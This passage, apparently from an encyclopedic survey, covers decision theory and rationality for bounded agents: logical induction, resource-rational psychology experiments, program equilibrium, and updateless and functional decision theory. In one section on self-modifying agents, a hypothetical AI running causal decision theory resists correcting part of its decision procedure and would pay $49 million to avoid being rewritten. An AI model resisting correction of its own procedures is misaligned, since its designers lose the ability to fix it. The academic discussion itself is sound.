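Other researchers have looked for standards that limited agents can satisfy. In 1977, I. J. Good recognised that people's probabilities change while they are still calculating, even without new evidence, and he called these dynamic probabilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates cannot be expected to follow the laws of probability, because obeying those laws takes computation. A theory of these estimates therefore needs a different test of their quality.

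Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They wanted to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what programs will output. Theories of choice for agents that are programs also need such probabilities. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes the idea as a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement on a given day is the price at which it will both buy and sell the share. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process proves more and more theorems.

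A trader is a program that buys and sells based on the prices. Each day, its holdings have a value under every assignment of true and false that the theorems proved so far don't rule out. The trader exploits the market if, over all days, these values have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a market that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit.

Among statements of the form "the *n*th digit of π is 7", for digits the agent has not yet computed, about a tenth will be true if no fast program can find a pattern in them. If the agent kept pricing shares in these statements at 5 cents, a simple trader could keep buying them and make about 5 cents on each, without limit, so the price must approach 10 cents. The agent therefore assigns sensible probabilities to statements it is far from being able to prove or disprove, whereas the classical axioms require a probability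 of 0 or 1 for each. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a logical inductor also learns patterns in mathematical truths, often long before it can check the individual cases, and develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs.

They also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, so meeting it is possible. But the criterion concerns only the long run. The market would still be a logical inductor if the prices of its first million days were replaced with nonsense. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* notes that the theory does not provide effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks, or any upper bound on what a bounded reasoner can do.

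Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, proposed a standard for choices, whereas logical induction is a standard for beliefs. Their agent faces an endless series of decision problems and, for each, picks an option and estimates the reward. It can also consult hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a certain reward. Roughly, the agent is rational if it does not overestimate its own rewards in the long run, tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often, and follows those that keep their promises of high rewards.

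Suppose the agent chooses every day between a sure 40 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some distant binary digit of π is 1. It cannot compute the digits in time. One hypothesis is that always choosing the ticket will earn at least 45 cents on average. When the agent tests this, the ticket pays about 50 cents on average, which supports the hypothesis. An agent that went on taking the 40 cents would violate the criterion. The agent can learn that the ticket is the better choice without knowing any of the digits or having coherent probabilities for them.

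Oesterheld and colleagues proved that agents with limited computation can meet this standard, but it applies only to how an agent learns over a whole series of decisions. So Lipman's chooser, who faces a single decision, could take either option and still meet it.

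## Resource-rational analysis and its experiments, 2009 to the present

People also make long series of decisions with limited time for each. Psychologists used to judge those decisions by the axioms of probability and expected utility, and they found that people violate the axioms in regular ways. In a 1974 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel stopped on, and then asked them to estimate it. People gave higher estimates when the wheel stopped on a high number, though the wheel had nothing to do with Africa. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from a number they have in mind, the *anchor*, and adjust it, but stop too soon.

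Whether people stop *too* soon depends on how much more time and computation they would need to continue. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015) were among the psychologists who began comparing people with a different standard, the best use of limited time and computation. They called this approach resource-rational analysis. It applies bounded optimality, which ranks the programs a machine can run, to the brain.

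### Deciding from one sample

Psychologists have asked people how long a cake will bake in total if it has already been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer is close to that of an ideal reasoner who knows how long cakes take. But individual answers vary about as much as the possible baking times do, as if each person had based their answer on just one or two cakes. Critics concluded that people don't reason as probability theory requires, since statisticians who estimate probabilities by sampling often use hundreds or thousands of samples.

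Vul, Goodman and colleagues argued in 2009, and again in *One and Done?* (2014), that a few samples are often enough for a good choice, even though they give a poor estimate of a probability. Drawing more samples, they argued, takes time that a person could spend on the next decision.

Suppose, for illustration, that someone has to choose between two options again and again. On the evidence, one of them has a probability *p* = 0.7 of being the better one. The person cannot work out this number but can imagine how things might turn out, and imagines the favoured option doing better 70% of the time. Each such sample takes 1 unit of time, and acting takes 10. The person chooses whichever option wins in most of the samples. If *q* is the probability that this is the favoured option, the probability of choosing correctly is

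qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one sample, *q* is 0.7 and the probability of a correct choice is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. With three, *q* is 0.784 and the probability is 0.61. The last column of the table counts correct choices over 1,430 units of time, a period that fits a whole number of choices in each row.

| Samples per choice | Probability of choosing correctly | Time per choice | Choices made | Correct choices expected |
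|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 10 | 143 | 71.5 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 11 | 130 | 75.4 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 13 | 110 | 67.5 |

An ideal reasoner always takes the favoured option and is right 70% of the time. Someone who draws one sample is right only 58% of the time, but gets more choices right in the long run than someone who draws three.

The best number of samples depends on the payoffs. In the table a wrong choice earns nothing. If it instead loses as much as a correct choice gains, random guessing earns nothing on average, and the best number of samples in this example rises from one to five. But additional samples are most useful when the probability is around 0.7, and Vul and colleagues averaged over all probabilities from 0.5 to 1. They found that with equal gains and losses, one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If a wrong choice loses nothing, a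 person shouldn't sample at all unless acting takes at least twice as long as sampling. They put the ratio of acting time to sampling time near ten in most laboratory tasks, but admitted that this was speculation. They also assumed that each sample is an independent draw from exactly the right probabilities. Producing such a sample could take a lot of calculation, so a person who decides from one sample may still have thought a lot.

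The theory predicts that people will draw more samples when more is at stake. Vul and colleagues tested this on 25 published studies in which people repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay, estimating from the choices how many samples people had used. The estimates rose with the amount at stake (a correlation of 0.61 on logarithmic scales). The studies differed in many other ways, so this is suggestive at most.

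Using few samples is dangerous when a rare outcome is catastrophic. Someone who decides whether to play Russian roulette by imagining a single pull of the trigger has a five in six chance of imagining an empty chamber. Vul and colleagues suggested that people may compensate by imagining extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants, which would also explain some of the errors that Tversky and Kahneman described.

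### From a problem to a predicted strategy

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned such arguments into a general method with five steps:

1. State the problem that some part of the mind has to solve, and what would count as solving it.
2. Propose which elementary operations the mind can use, what they cost, and how much greater accuracy is worth.
3. Derive the strategy that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
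4. Compare its predictions with what people do.
5. If they differ, revise the account of the problem or of the mind's limits and repeat, or stop if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

In the third step, the best strategy *h* for a brain *B* is

h* = argmax over h in H_B of { E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)] }

H_B is the set of strategies the brain can carry out, and u(result) is the value of the resulting judgement or decision. The cost depends on the time t_h the strategy takes, the mental resources ρ it uses, and the value λ of using those resources for something else. Russell and Subramanian's formula needs no such cost term. Lieder and Griffiths give a similar formula for a whole life, but to study a single decision they must subtract what the time would have been worth later.

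Anchoring shows how the method works. The problem is to estimate a number, and the available operation is to consider a small change to the current estimate and accept or reject it. Suppose, for illustration, that the first guess is 16 minutes out, that each adjustment halves the remaining error on average, and that each minute of error loses 1 point. Successive adjustments then save 8, 4, 2 and 1 points. If the penalty for each adjustment is 1.5 points, the best strategy is to make three and remain 2 minutes out. If the penalty is 3 points, it is best to make two and remain 4 minutes out. *Pause before action* reports simulations with the same pattern, in which thinking carries a penalty and its net benefit rises to a peak and then declines.

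The best strategy therefore leaves estimates too close to the anchor. It also implies that people should adjust more when errors are more serious and less when time is more valuable.

### Predicting when the bus will leave

Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested this prediction online. They recruited 30 people and kept the 24 who showed they understood the task. Participants saw a bus timetable, ten past departure times and the time at which a passenger reached the stop, and predicted when the passenger would leave. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points, worth one cent. Everyone made 20 predictions in each of four conditions, which combined two penalties for error (none or 10 points per unit) with two for time (none or 30 points per second).

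The experimenters gave these participants no anchor, but the pattern of predictions suggested that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes. People might have produced the same pattern without anchoring, so the experimenters ran another version with 60 recruits, of whom they kept 43. Before each prediction, participants now had to say whether the passenger would leave before or after a certain time. They predicted an average delay of 12.06 minutes when that time was late and 10.03 minutes when it was early.

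The table gives the percentage of the distance from the anchor to the actual departure time that people's predictions covered.

| What cost points | No anchor supplied | Anchor supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Neither errors nor time | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both versions, people adjusted most when they lost points only for errors and least when they lost points only for time, as the theory predicts. The differences between conditions are better evidence than the percentages, because a computer drew each departure time at random from a plausible range and even a perfect forecaster would have fallen short of 100%.

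The results show that people respond to costs in the right direction, but not that they make the optimal number of adjustments. Lieder and colleagues point out that they used only two levels of each cost. People might adjust their effort gradually, as the theory holds, or they might just switch between a fast and a slow way of estimating.

### Watching people plan

Planning allows a more detailed test, because a planner has to choose what to think about as well as when to stop. Lieder and Griffiths report that in early experiments people's planning achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time spent. Their individual steps matched the optimal strategy only about 55% of the time, so people often did nearly as well by taking different steps.

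Psychologists made these steps visible with a computer game in which a player moves a spider across a web. Each route has three moves, and every place on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points. Before moving, the player can click on a place to uncover its value, but must then wait three seconds. Each click stands for one step of thought, and the wait stands for the time that step takes. At first, players could click only on places next to the start or next to a place they had already uncovered.

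The researchers calculated the optimal strategy for clicking and compared it with simpler rules. On average, players earned 0.92 points per round less than they could have with the same number of clicks, and 4.94 more than if they had clicked at random. The optimal strategy gave the best predictions for 45 of the players, and versions of a rule called best-first search did so for another 41. Best-first search means looking further along whichever route seems best so far. It earned nearly as much as the optimal strategy in this game, so the result doesn't show whether people were adapting to the game or would have used that rule anywhere.

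The next experiment therefore put the large gains and losses in different places for three groups of roughly 90 to 110 people. When the large amounts were all at the first step of a route, people tended to check the first step of several routes. When the large amounts were all at the last step, people tended to follow one route to its end. When they could be anywhere, people again used something like best-first search. A single fixed rule could not have produced all three patterns. In the third group, though, best-first search with a simple stopping rule predicted people's clicks better than the optimal strategy did.

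When people could click anywhere, they consistently searched forwards more often than was optimal. In a game where large values were equally likely at every step, 92.4% of their clicks went forwards from the start or from a place they had already uncovered, compared with 75.5% for the optimal strategy. Adding a preference for thinking forwards to the model greatly improved its predictions. The preference did little harm to players' results, and when the largest values were at the end, players looked there first despite it. The researchers suspected that the preference reflects some further limit of the mind, which they could not identify.

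Researchers have since applied the approach to everyday skills. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* uses a chess engine and a large collection of online games to show that players spend longer on a move when thinking is likely to help more, and that they take into account what they lose by using the time. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical resource rationality explains human reading behaviour*, apply a version of the theory to reading.

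### Choosing costs to fit the behaviour

The forward preference illustrates a common objection to resource-rational analysis, which is that whenever people depart from the predicted strategy, a researcher can add a limit or change a penalty until the prediction matches what they do. In the anchoring example, making two adjustments is optimal if each carries a penalty of between 2 and 4 points, and making only one is optimal if the penalty is between 4 and 8.

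In a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Bates, Sims and Jacobs complained that nothing restricts what counts as a constraint. Researchers invoke limited time to explain decisions, limited storage to explain memory, and limited effort to explain language. Bates and colleagues proposed using one constraint everywhere, a limit on how much information the mind can transmit from one stage of processing to the next.

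Lieder and Griffiths accept that the danger is real. They recommend measuring people's limits independently, for example by testing memory or mental speed. Where that is impossible, they recommend judging a model by how well it predicts behaviour that was not used to set the costs. They concede that few independent measurements exist and that this makes the models hard to refute in practice. Their method does allow researchers to conclude that people are not resource-rational, because its fifth step lets them stop with the discrepancy unexplained. Some studies have concluded this, finding for instance that people gather more evidence than is optimal when they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving.

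The objection has less force against experiments like the one about buses, because the experimenters changed the costs and could predict the direction of the effect without knowing what an adjustment costs. It is also weaker when the theory predicts behaviour that nobody has yet observed. Lieder and Griffiths describe a computer search for the best way to choose between bets when little is at stake and one outcome is much more likely than the rest. The search produced a strategy new to psychologists, which is to look only at what each bet pays for the most likely outcome and take the first bet that pays enough. A later experiment found that people use this strategy in just those situations. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes another way to limit a theorist's freedom to choose costs, which is to explain errors in different tasks with a single model. The model assumes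 that people draw few samples and so stay too close to their starting point, which is an anchor if someone else supplies it and their own previous answer otherwise.

### Who finds the best strategy

Finding the best strategy for a problem can be much harder than solving the problem itself. In the spider game, a player chooses among eight routes, but deciding what to uncover next is a problem with over four billion possible states.

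Lieder and Griffiths reply that people never have to solve the harder problem, because evolution, childhood development and learning have usually produced a good strategy already, and the person only has to use it. These processes play the role that the designer plays for the mail sorter.

*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (2020), co-written by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, argues that this reply only moves the difficulty, and proves that the problem left to evolution is itself intractable. Evolution's problem is also intractable under two rival theories, one on which the mind has a toolbox of simple rules and one on which it consists of many specialised parts. Evolution could tractably produce a classically rational agent, but that agent would face intractable problems.

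The proofs concern exact solutions to every case, so they don't show that evolution cannot find strategies that work well enough in the cases that arose. Lieder and Griffiths acknowledge that people's strategies are unlikely to be perfectly resource-rational, and they offer a weaker definition on which a strategy need only be the best given limited information about the environment. But resource-rational analysis was supposed to help psychologists choose among the endless mechanisms that could produce the same behaviour by picking out the best one. If people have merely a good strategy, and many strategies are about equally good, psychologists can no longer use the theory to predict which one to expect.

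The objection is to inferring, from the fact that a strategy would be best, that people use it. It does not affect the definition of the best strategy.

### Explaining a judgement and justifying it

A good explanation of why people reason as they do need not imply that they ought to reason that way. Lieder and Griffiths are not entirely consistent on this point. They describe their approach as a "methodological device", not a new standard for assessing human judgement, but they also propose that psychologists redefine cognitive bias as a departure from resource rationality. They hold that a strategy derived through this approach can serve as a standard only once researchers have empirically established the limits assumed in deriving it.

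Even accurate measurements of those limits would not be enough. Evolution favours strategies that helped people's ancestors to reproduce, and learning favours those that brought rewards in the past. A strategy could be the best possible by either measure and still serve a person's current aims poorly. Judging a person by resource rationality requires putting that person's own aims and present surroundings into the formula, and there is less reason to expect people to meet that standard.

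A strategy that meets it can still produce wrong answers, as the mail sorter's best program did. Lieder and Griffiths observe that many people have shallow and muddled ideas about subjects such as astronomy. If those ideas hardly ever affect a decision that matters, a mind that puts little effort into them may be using its resources well, even though the ideas are false.

The standard is also useful for giving advice. Lieder and Griffiths suggest using computers to find simple strategies that suit human limits, and teaching people those instead of the laws of probability. But they warn that a memorisation strategy designed for someone who can hold seven items in mind might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four.

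## Theories written for agents that are programs, 2009 to 2017

Parfit's hitchhiker needs a drug or a hypnotist to change how he chooses, but a program can do it by editing its own code. Anyone who has the code can also read it or run a copy to see what the program will do, as *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) points out, so the predictor in Newcomb's problem no longer seems far-fetched. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) imagine an AI system whose own programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Whoever writes such a system has to give it some decision procedure, and other people who read that procedure may treat the system differently.

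### Submitting a program

Game theorists had studied a simple version of this choice since the 1980s. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe CliqueBot, a program that several earlier writers had devised. It cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two players who submit CliqueBot get 2 each. Neither can gain by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) treats the choice of program as a move in an ordinary game.

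CliqueBot defects against a program that differs from it by a single space. Barasz and colleagues therefore studied FairBot, which searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Although each FairBot's choice depends on the other's, a result in logic called Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs then find the proof and cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) stresses that they do so without checking whether they are copies of each other.

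Causal decision theory can handle the choice of which program to submit. The other program will read the submission, so submitting CliqueBot to a player who has also submitted it causes that player's program to cooperate. The theory has difficulty when a program that is already running must choose but cannot causally affect a copy or prediction of itself.

### Updateless and timeless decision theory

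The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009, in a post on the forum LessWrong. Soares and Fallenstein find two ideas in it. The first is that an agent should choose a policy instead of an act. The agent works out which policy looked best before it observed anything, then does what that policy prescribes for what it has observed.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she draws a low card and shows it, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob understands how Alice thinks, so if she always shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card. That policy loses 50 cents on average. If she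 never shows her card, Bob always says 0.5 and she always loses 25 cents. An updateless Alice therefore keeps a low card hidden, although showing it would save her 25 cents.

McClennen's resolute chooser also sticks to the plan that was best at the outset, but he has adopted that plan, whereas updateless Alice may never have thought about the game before drawing her card. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that she has to choose a rule and also ignore her observation while she compares rules. If she compared them knowing that her card was low, the rule of showing low cards would still come out best.

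The agent's earlier expectations have to cover every situation it might meet. Demski and Garrabrant regard this as a serious difficulty, because a realistic agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along. How the agent should treat mathematical facts is also unclear. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether an agent that has worked out a digit of π should still care about what happens if the digit is different, even though a different digit is logically impossible.

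Dai's second idea concerns what the agent imagines changing when it considers an alternative. Eliezer Yudkowsky reached it independently and made it the basis of his timeless decision theory, published in 2010. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2023, first circulated in 2013) explains the idea with two ancient calculating machines. Engineers in Central America build one and scholars in China build the other, with no contact between them. Both machines multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An observer who cannot do the multiplication assigns a probability of one half to the third digit of the result being odd. If one machine then shows an odd third digit, the observer should be sure that the other will too, provided that both work properly.

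In an ordinary causal diagram, nothing connects the two machines' outputs once the observer knows how both machines work, so the second machine's digit wrongly keeps its probability of one half. To fix this, Yudkowsky adds a node for the product, with arrows to both outputs. An agent that follows timeless decision theory adds a similar node for the output of its own decision process, with arrows to its own act and to anything else that runs the same process. It then chooses as if it were setting the value of that node. In a prisoner's dilemma, it cooperates with an opponent it knows is running timeless decision theory and defects against one that always cooperates, whereas FairBot cooperates with both.

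### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, restated these ideas in a form close to causal decision theory. Write *P* for the agent's probabilities, *G* for a graph of what depends on what, *x* for what the agent has observed and *V* for utility. Let *F* be the variable in the agent's model that stands for the output of functional decision theory (FDT) when its inputs are exactly P, G and x. The agent's choice is then

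FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over acts *a* of E[V | do(F = a)]

The operation "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets a variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. Causal decision theory has almost the same formula, E[V | do(Act = a), x], but the intervention is on the agent's physical act.

In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, the graph has an arrow from *F* to the agent's act and another from *F* to the prediction. If *F* is "one box", the agent takes one box and the opaque box is full with probability 0.99. If *F* is "both", the agent takes both and the opaque box is full with probability 0.01. The expected values are

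one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

so FDT takes one box. The causal formula gives the opaque box the same probability of being full in both calculations, so taking both always looks $1,000 better.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays against a twin who reasons exactly as she does. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Both twins' acts depend on *F*, so the agent compares $1,000,000 for "cooperate" with $1,000 for "defect", and cooperates. A causal decision theorist holds the twin's act fixed, finds that defecting adds $1,000 either way, and defects. Her twin does the same, so each gets $1,000.

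FDT can cooperate even when the copy is imperfect. Suppose that the other player makes the same choice as the agent with probability *m* and the opposite choice otherwise. The expected payoff is then $1,000,000 × m for cooperating and $1,000 × m + $1,001,000 × (1 − m) for defecting, so FDT cooperates whenever *m* is above 0.5005.

Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box and cooperating with the twin. It disagrees with FDT when an act is evidence of something that does not depend on the agent's decision function. In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and infallible predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. Once she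 has the letter, paying would be evidence that there are no termites, so evidential decision theory recommends it. But whether there are termites does not depend on her decision function, so FDT recommends refusing, as does causal decision theory.

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) argues that causal decision theory needs no replacement. Neal thinks a nearly perfect prediction of a person would require simulating the person's thoughts, and the chooser could not then tell whether she was the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice does cause the money to be there. If she thinks the two are equally likely and cares about what the original receives, her causal calculation is that taking one box gains 0.5 × $1,000,000 and loses 0.5 × $1,000. This is a good answer for predictors that run a copy, but it helps less with programs, because FairBot predicts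 another program by finding a proof about it and never runs it.

### What a causal agent would turn itself into

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that runs causal decision theory and can edit its own code. Someone is about to copy it and make it play the prisoner's dilemma against the copy, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. If the agent leaves its code unchanged, both will defect and get 1. If it first rewrites itself to cooperate, the copy will inherit the change and both will get 2. The rewrite causes the copy to cooperate, so causal decision theory recommends it. But if the agent cannot rewrite itself until after it has been copied, the theory recommends no change, because editing one program has no effect on the other.

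For illustration, suppose that the agent can rewrite itself today and will meet two Newcomb predictors next week. One scanned its code yesterday and the other will scan it tomorrow. Today's rewrite can affect what the second predictor finds, so the agent wants its successor to take one box there. The rewrite cannot affect yesterday's scan, so with the first predictor the agent wants its successor to take both. If each predictor is right 99% of the time about the program that eventually plays, the results are these:

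| Program | Scanned before the rewrite | Scanned after the rewrite | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory, never rewritten | both boxes, $11,000 | both boxes, $11,000 | $22,000 |
| The successor it would choose | both boxes, $11,000 | one box, $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT from the start | one box, $990,000 | one box, $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The agent would not turn itself into the program in the last row, because it calculates that a successor that took one box from the first predictor would forgo $1,000.

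Soares and Fallenstein give a case where this costs the agent much more. A researcher has a copy of the agent's original code and a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Once the researcher releases the virus, only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it, and the researcher will release it only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent could rewrite itself beforehand to refuse. But the researcher's prediction is based on the original code, so the agent believes it cannot change the prediction and expects the threat whatever it does. It therefore believes that rewriting itself to refuse would increase its loss from $100 million to $150 million. In one version of the case, it would pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten in this way.

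Causal decision theory is therefore self-effacing in a limited sense, because it requires agents to stop using it to reason about predictions they can still influence. Parfit was thinking of theories whose followers would end up not believing them. The successor, however, need not believe that causal decision theory is false, and its code may contain nothing about which theory is correct. It also still takes both boxes from the first predictor, as the theory requires.

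Yudkowsky and Soares count even this against the theory, because they expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. They know that some causal decision theorists, such as Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time and call it rational, but they prefer to reserve the word "rational" for decision procedures that the best theory of action endorses. They add that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, since she would get more of what she wanted. They think it would be strange to have to hide textbooks of the correct theory from her.

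Parfit would not have found it so strange, since he denied that the effects of believing a theory are evidence about its truth. Yudkowsky and Soares also cannot use self-effacement as a general test, because their own theory, FDT, would fail it. They grant that a mind reader could pay $1,000,000 to everyone who follows evidential decision theory. An FDT agent that expected to be scanned tomorrow would benefit from rewriting itself today to follow that theory instead. So they claim only that FDT is stable in "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand.

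Yudkowsky and Soares have no formal definition of fairness, and they describe a case that shows why one is hard to find. Someone keeps a copy of an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) and punishes anyone who makes the same choice as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people choose, yet the FDT agent is always punished, while others can avoid it.

Soares and Fallenstein have a better argument, and it doesn't depend on which theory is true. A self-improving program that starts with causal decision theory would correct only part of what they consider the fault in its decision procedure, and would resist correcting the rest. Its designers therefore can't rely on self-improvement to make up for a poor choice of original procedure.

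### A standard for acts and a procedure to run

Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT as a normative principle for action, and they hold that the hitchhiker is right to pay once he is safely in town. This is a stronger claim than advice about which programs to build. Such advice would be compatible with causal decision theory as the standard for acts, much as Parfit thought that the hitchhiker should become trustworthy and that paying would still be irrational.

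Functional decision theory (FDT) is applied even to an agent who can see that a prediction has gone wrong. In another blackmail case, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, and the blackmailer tries to threaten only those who will pay. Suppose that, when someone would refuse, she still threatens them by mistake with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then loses $1,000,000 × *e* on average and a policy of paying loses $1,000, so under FDT, the agent should refuse whenever *e* is below 0.1%. This applies even to someone who has already received the threat and will certainly lose $1,000,000 by refusing. Critics have since relied heavily on such cases.

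FDT is also supposed to be a procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that, given a probabilistic model and an account of what depends on the function's output, it yields "a concrete step-by-step procedure". The agent sets *F*, the function's output, to each act in turn, calculates the expected utility, and does the act with the highest. They admit that nobody could do this with a realistic model of the world, but they expect limited versions of FDT to keep its advantages over limited versions of its rivals. Soares and Fallenstein had aimed only to define the best decision, using a definition that no machine would ever run.

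So the 2017 theory is offered as both a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure, with one formula for both, since the correct act is the one that the procedure would output. Unlike bounded optimality, it does not rank procedures. Yudkowsky and Soares considered a variant in which the agent considers what would happen if it used some other decision function, and imitates the best one, but they saw no advantage in it. The predictor has predicted the function that the agent actually uses, so the agent would still have to imagine that function giving a different output.

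Because *F* stands for the output of FDT, the formula best fits an agent that runs FDT. If a man takes one box out of habit, the predictor has presumably modelled his habit, and the formula does not specify what he should imagine changing.

### If the function had a different output

Logic determines what a function outputs on a given input. If FDT outputs "one box" on certain inputs, there is no possible world where it outputs "both" on the same inputs, just as there is none where 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Yet the agent still has to consider what would happen if, in the notation of *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), f(x) = c when in fact f(x) = b. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible, and researchers in this field also call them logical counterfactuals.

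An obvious way to answer is to see what one can prove from the supposition. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can go badly even when an agent only has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent knows its own code and looks for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let *S* be the statement "if I take the 5 I get $5, and if I take the 10 I get nothing".

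1. If *S* has a proof, the agent will find it and take the 5.
2. The first half of *S* is then true. The second half is true as well, because in standard logic an "if" statement with a false first part counts as true, and the agent does not take the 10.
3. So *S* is true if it is provable, and the agent's formal system can verify this.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove *S*.

Given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Here, the theorem that lets two FairBots cooperate leads the agent to pass up an extra $5 for no reason, and more thought will not correct the mistake.

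One could instead make the agent choose at random occasionally and learn what each act leads to. This works for the two bills. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes an agent that gets a large reward if a predictor expects it to take the 5. The predictor cannot foresee the agent's random choices, so those choices do not affect what it expects, and taking the 10 at random always yields $5 more than taking the 5 at random. The agent therefore learns to take the 10 almost every time and misses the large reward, because its random choices do not teach it how being an agent that takes the 10 affects the prediction.

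Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the question by making the graph *G* an input, which someone has to supply with the arrows from *F* already drawn. Pearl had worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody had worked out how to infer arrows that represent logical dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this "perhaps the largest open problem" for their theory. Soares and Fallenstein had asked how an agent could recognise its own algorithm in a program that is written in another language or only roughly resembles it. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical counterfactuals among the major open problems.

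Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is impossible, and ordinary people notice when others are predicting them. These facts give some reason to expect usable rules of thumb. But a mathematician who does this doesn't yet know which of the two is impossible, whereas an FDT agent may be almost certain what it will choose and must still imagine choosing something else.

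In the standard problems, the philosopher who describes the case also decides which arrows are in the graph. Suppose a Newcomb predictor decides whether to fill the box by looking only at the name of the company that made the agent, and is right 90% of the time because most of that company's programs take one box. An agent following FDT takes one box if the prediction depends on its decision function, but takes both if the prediction only correlates with its choice. The agent would have to know which is the case before it could use the formula.

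## The charge that functional decision theory confuses acts with procedures, 2018 to the present

Someone can accept the graph in a standard problem and still deny that functional decision theory (FDT) picks out the rational act. Yudkowsky and Soares support their theory mainly by its results: agents who follow it get more of what they want. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed their paper for a journal and asked for major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, then made his objections public. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, restated the central one in the vocabulary of moral philosophy, using the distinction between a criterion of rightness and a decision procedure. In outline, the charge is this:

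1. The main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it get more utility than agents who follow its rivals.
2. If that is true, it shows that it is good to be an agent who chooses in this way.
3. Causal and evidential decision theory are claims about which acts are rational in a given situation, not about which kind of agent it is good to be.
4. It can be good to be a certain kind of agent even though some of that agent's acts are irrational.
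5. So the success of FDT agents does not show that their acts are rational.

The fourth step is Parfit's, and the man who drugs himself against the robber is an example of it. Defenders of FDT could block the conclusion by arguing that an act is rational when the procedure that produces it is rational. Gauthier defended such a principle, and Parfit attacked it. Schwarz complained that Yudkowsky and Soares mention neither Gauthier nor the philosopher Justin Fisher, whose "disposition-based decision theory" closely resembles theirs.

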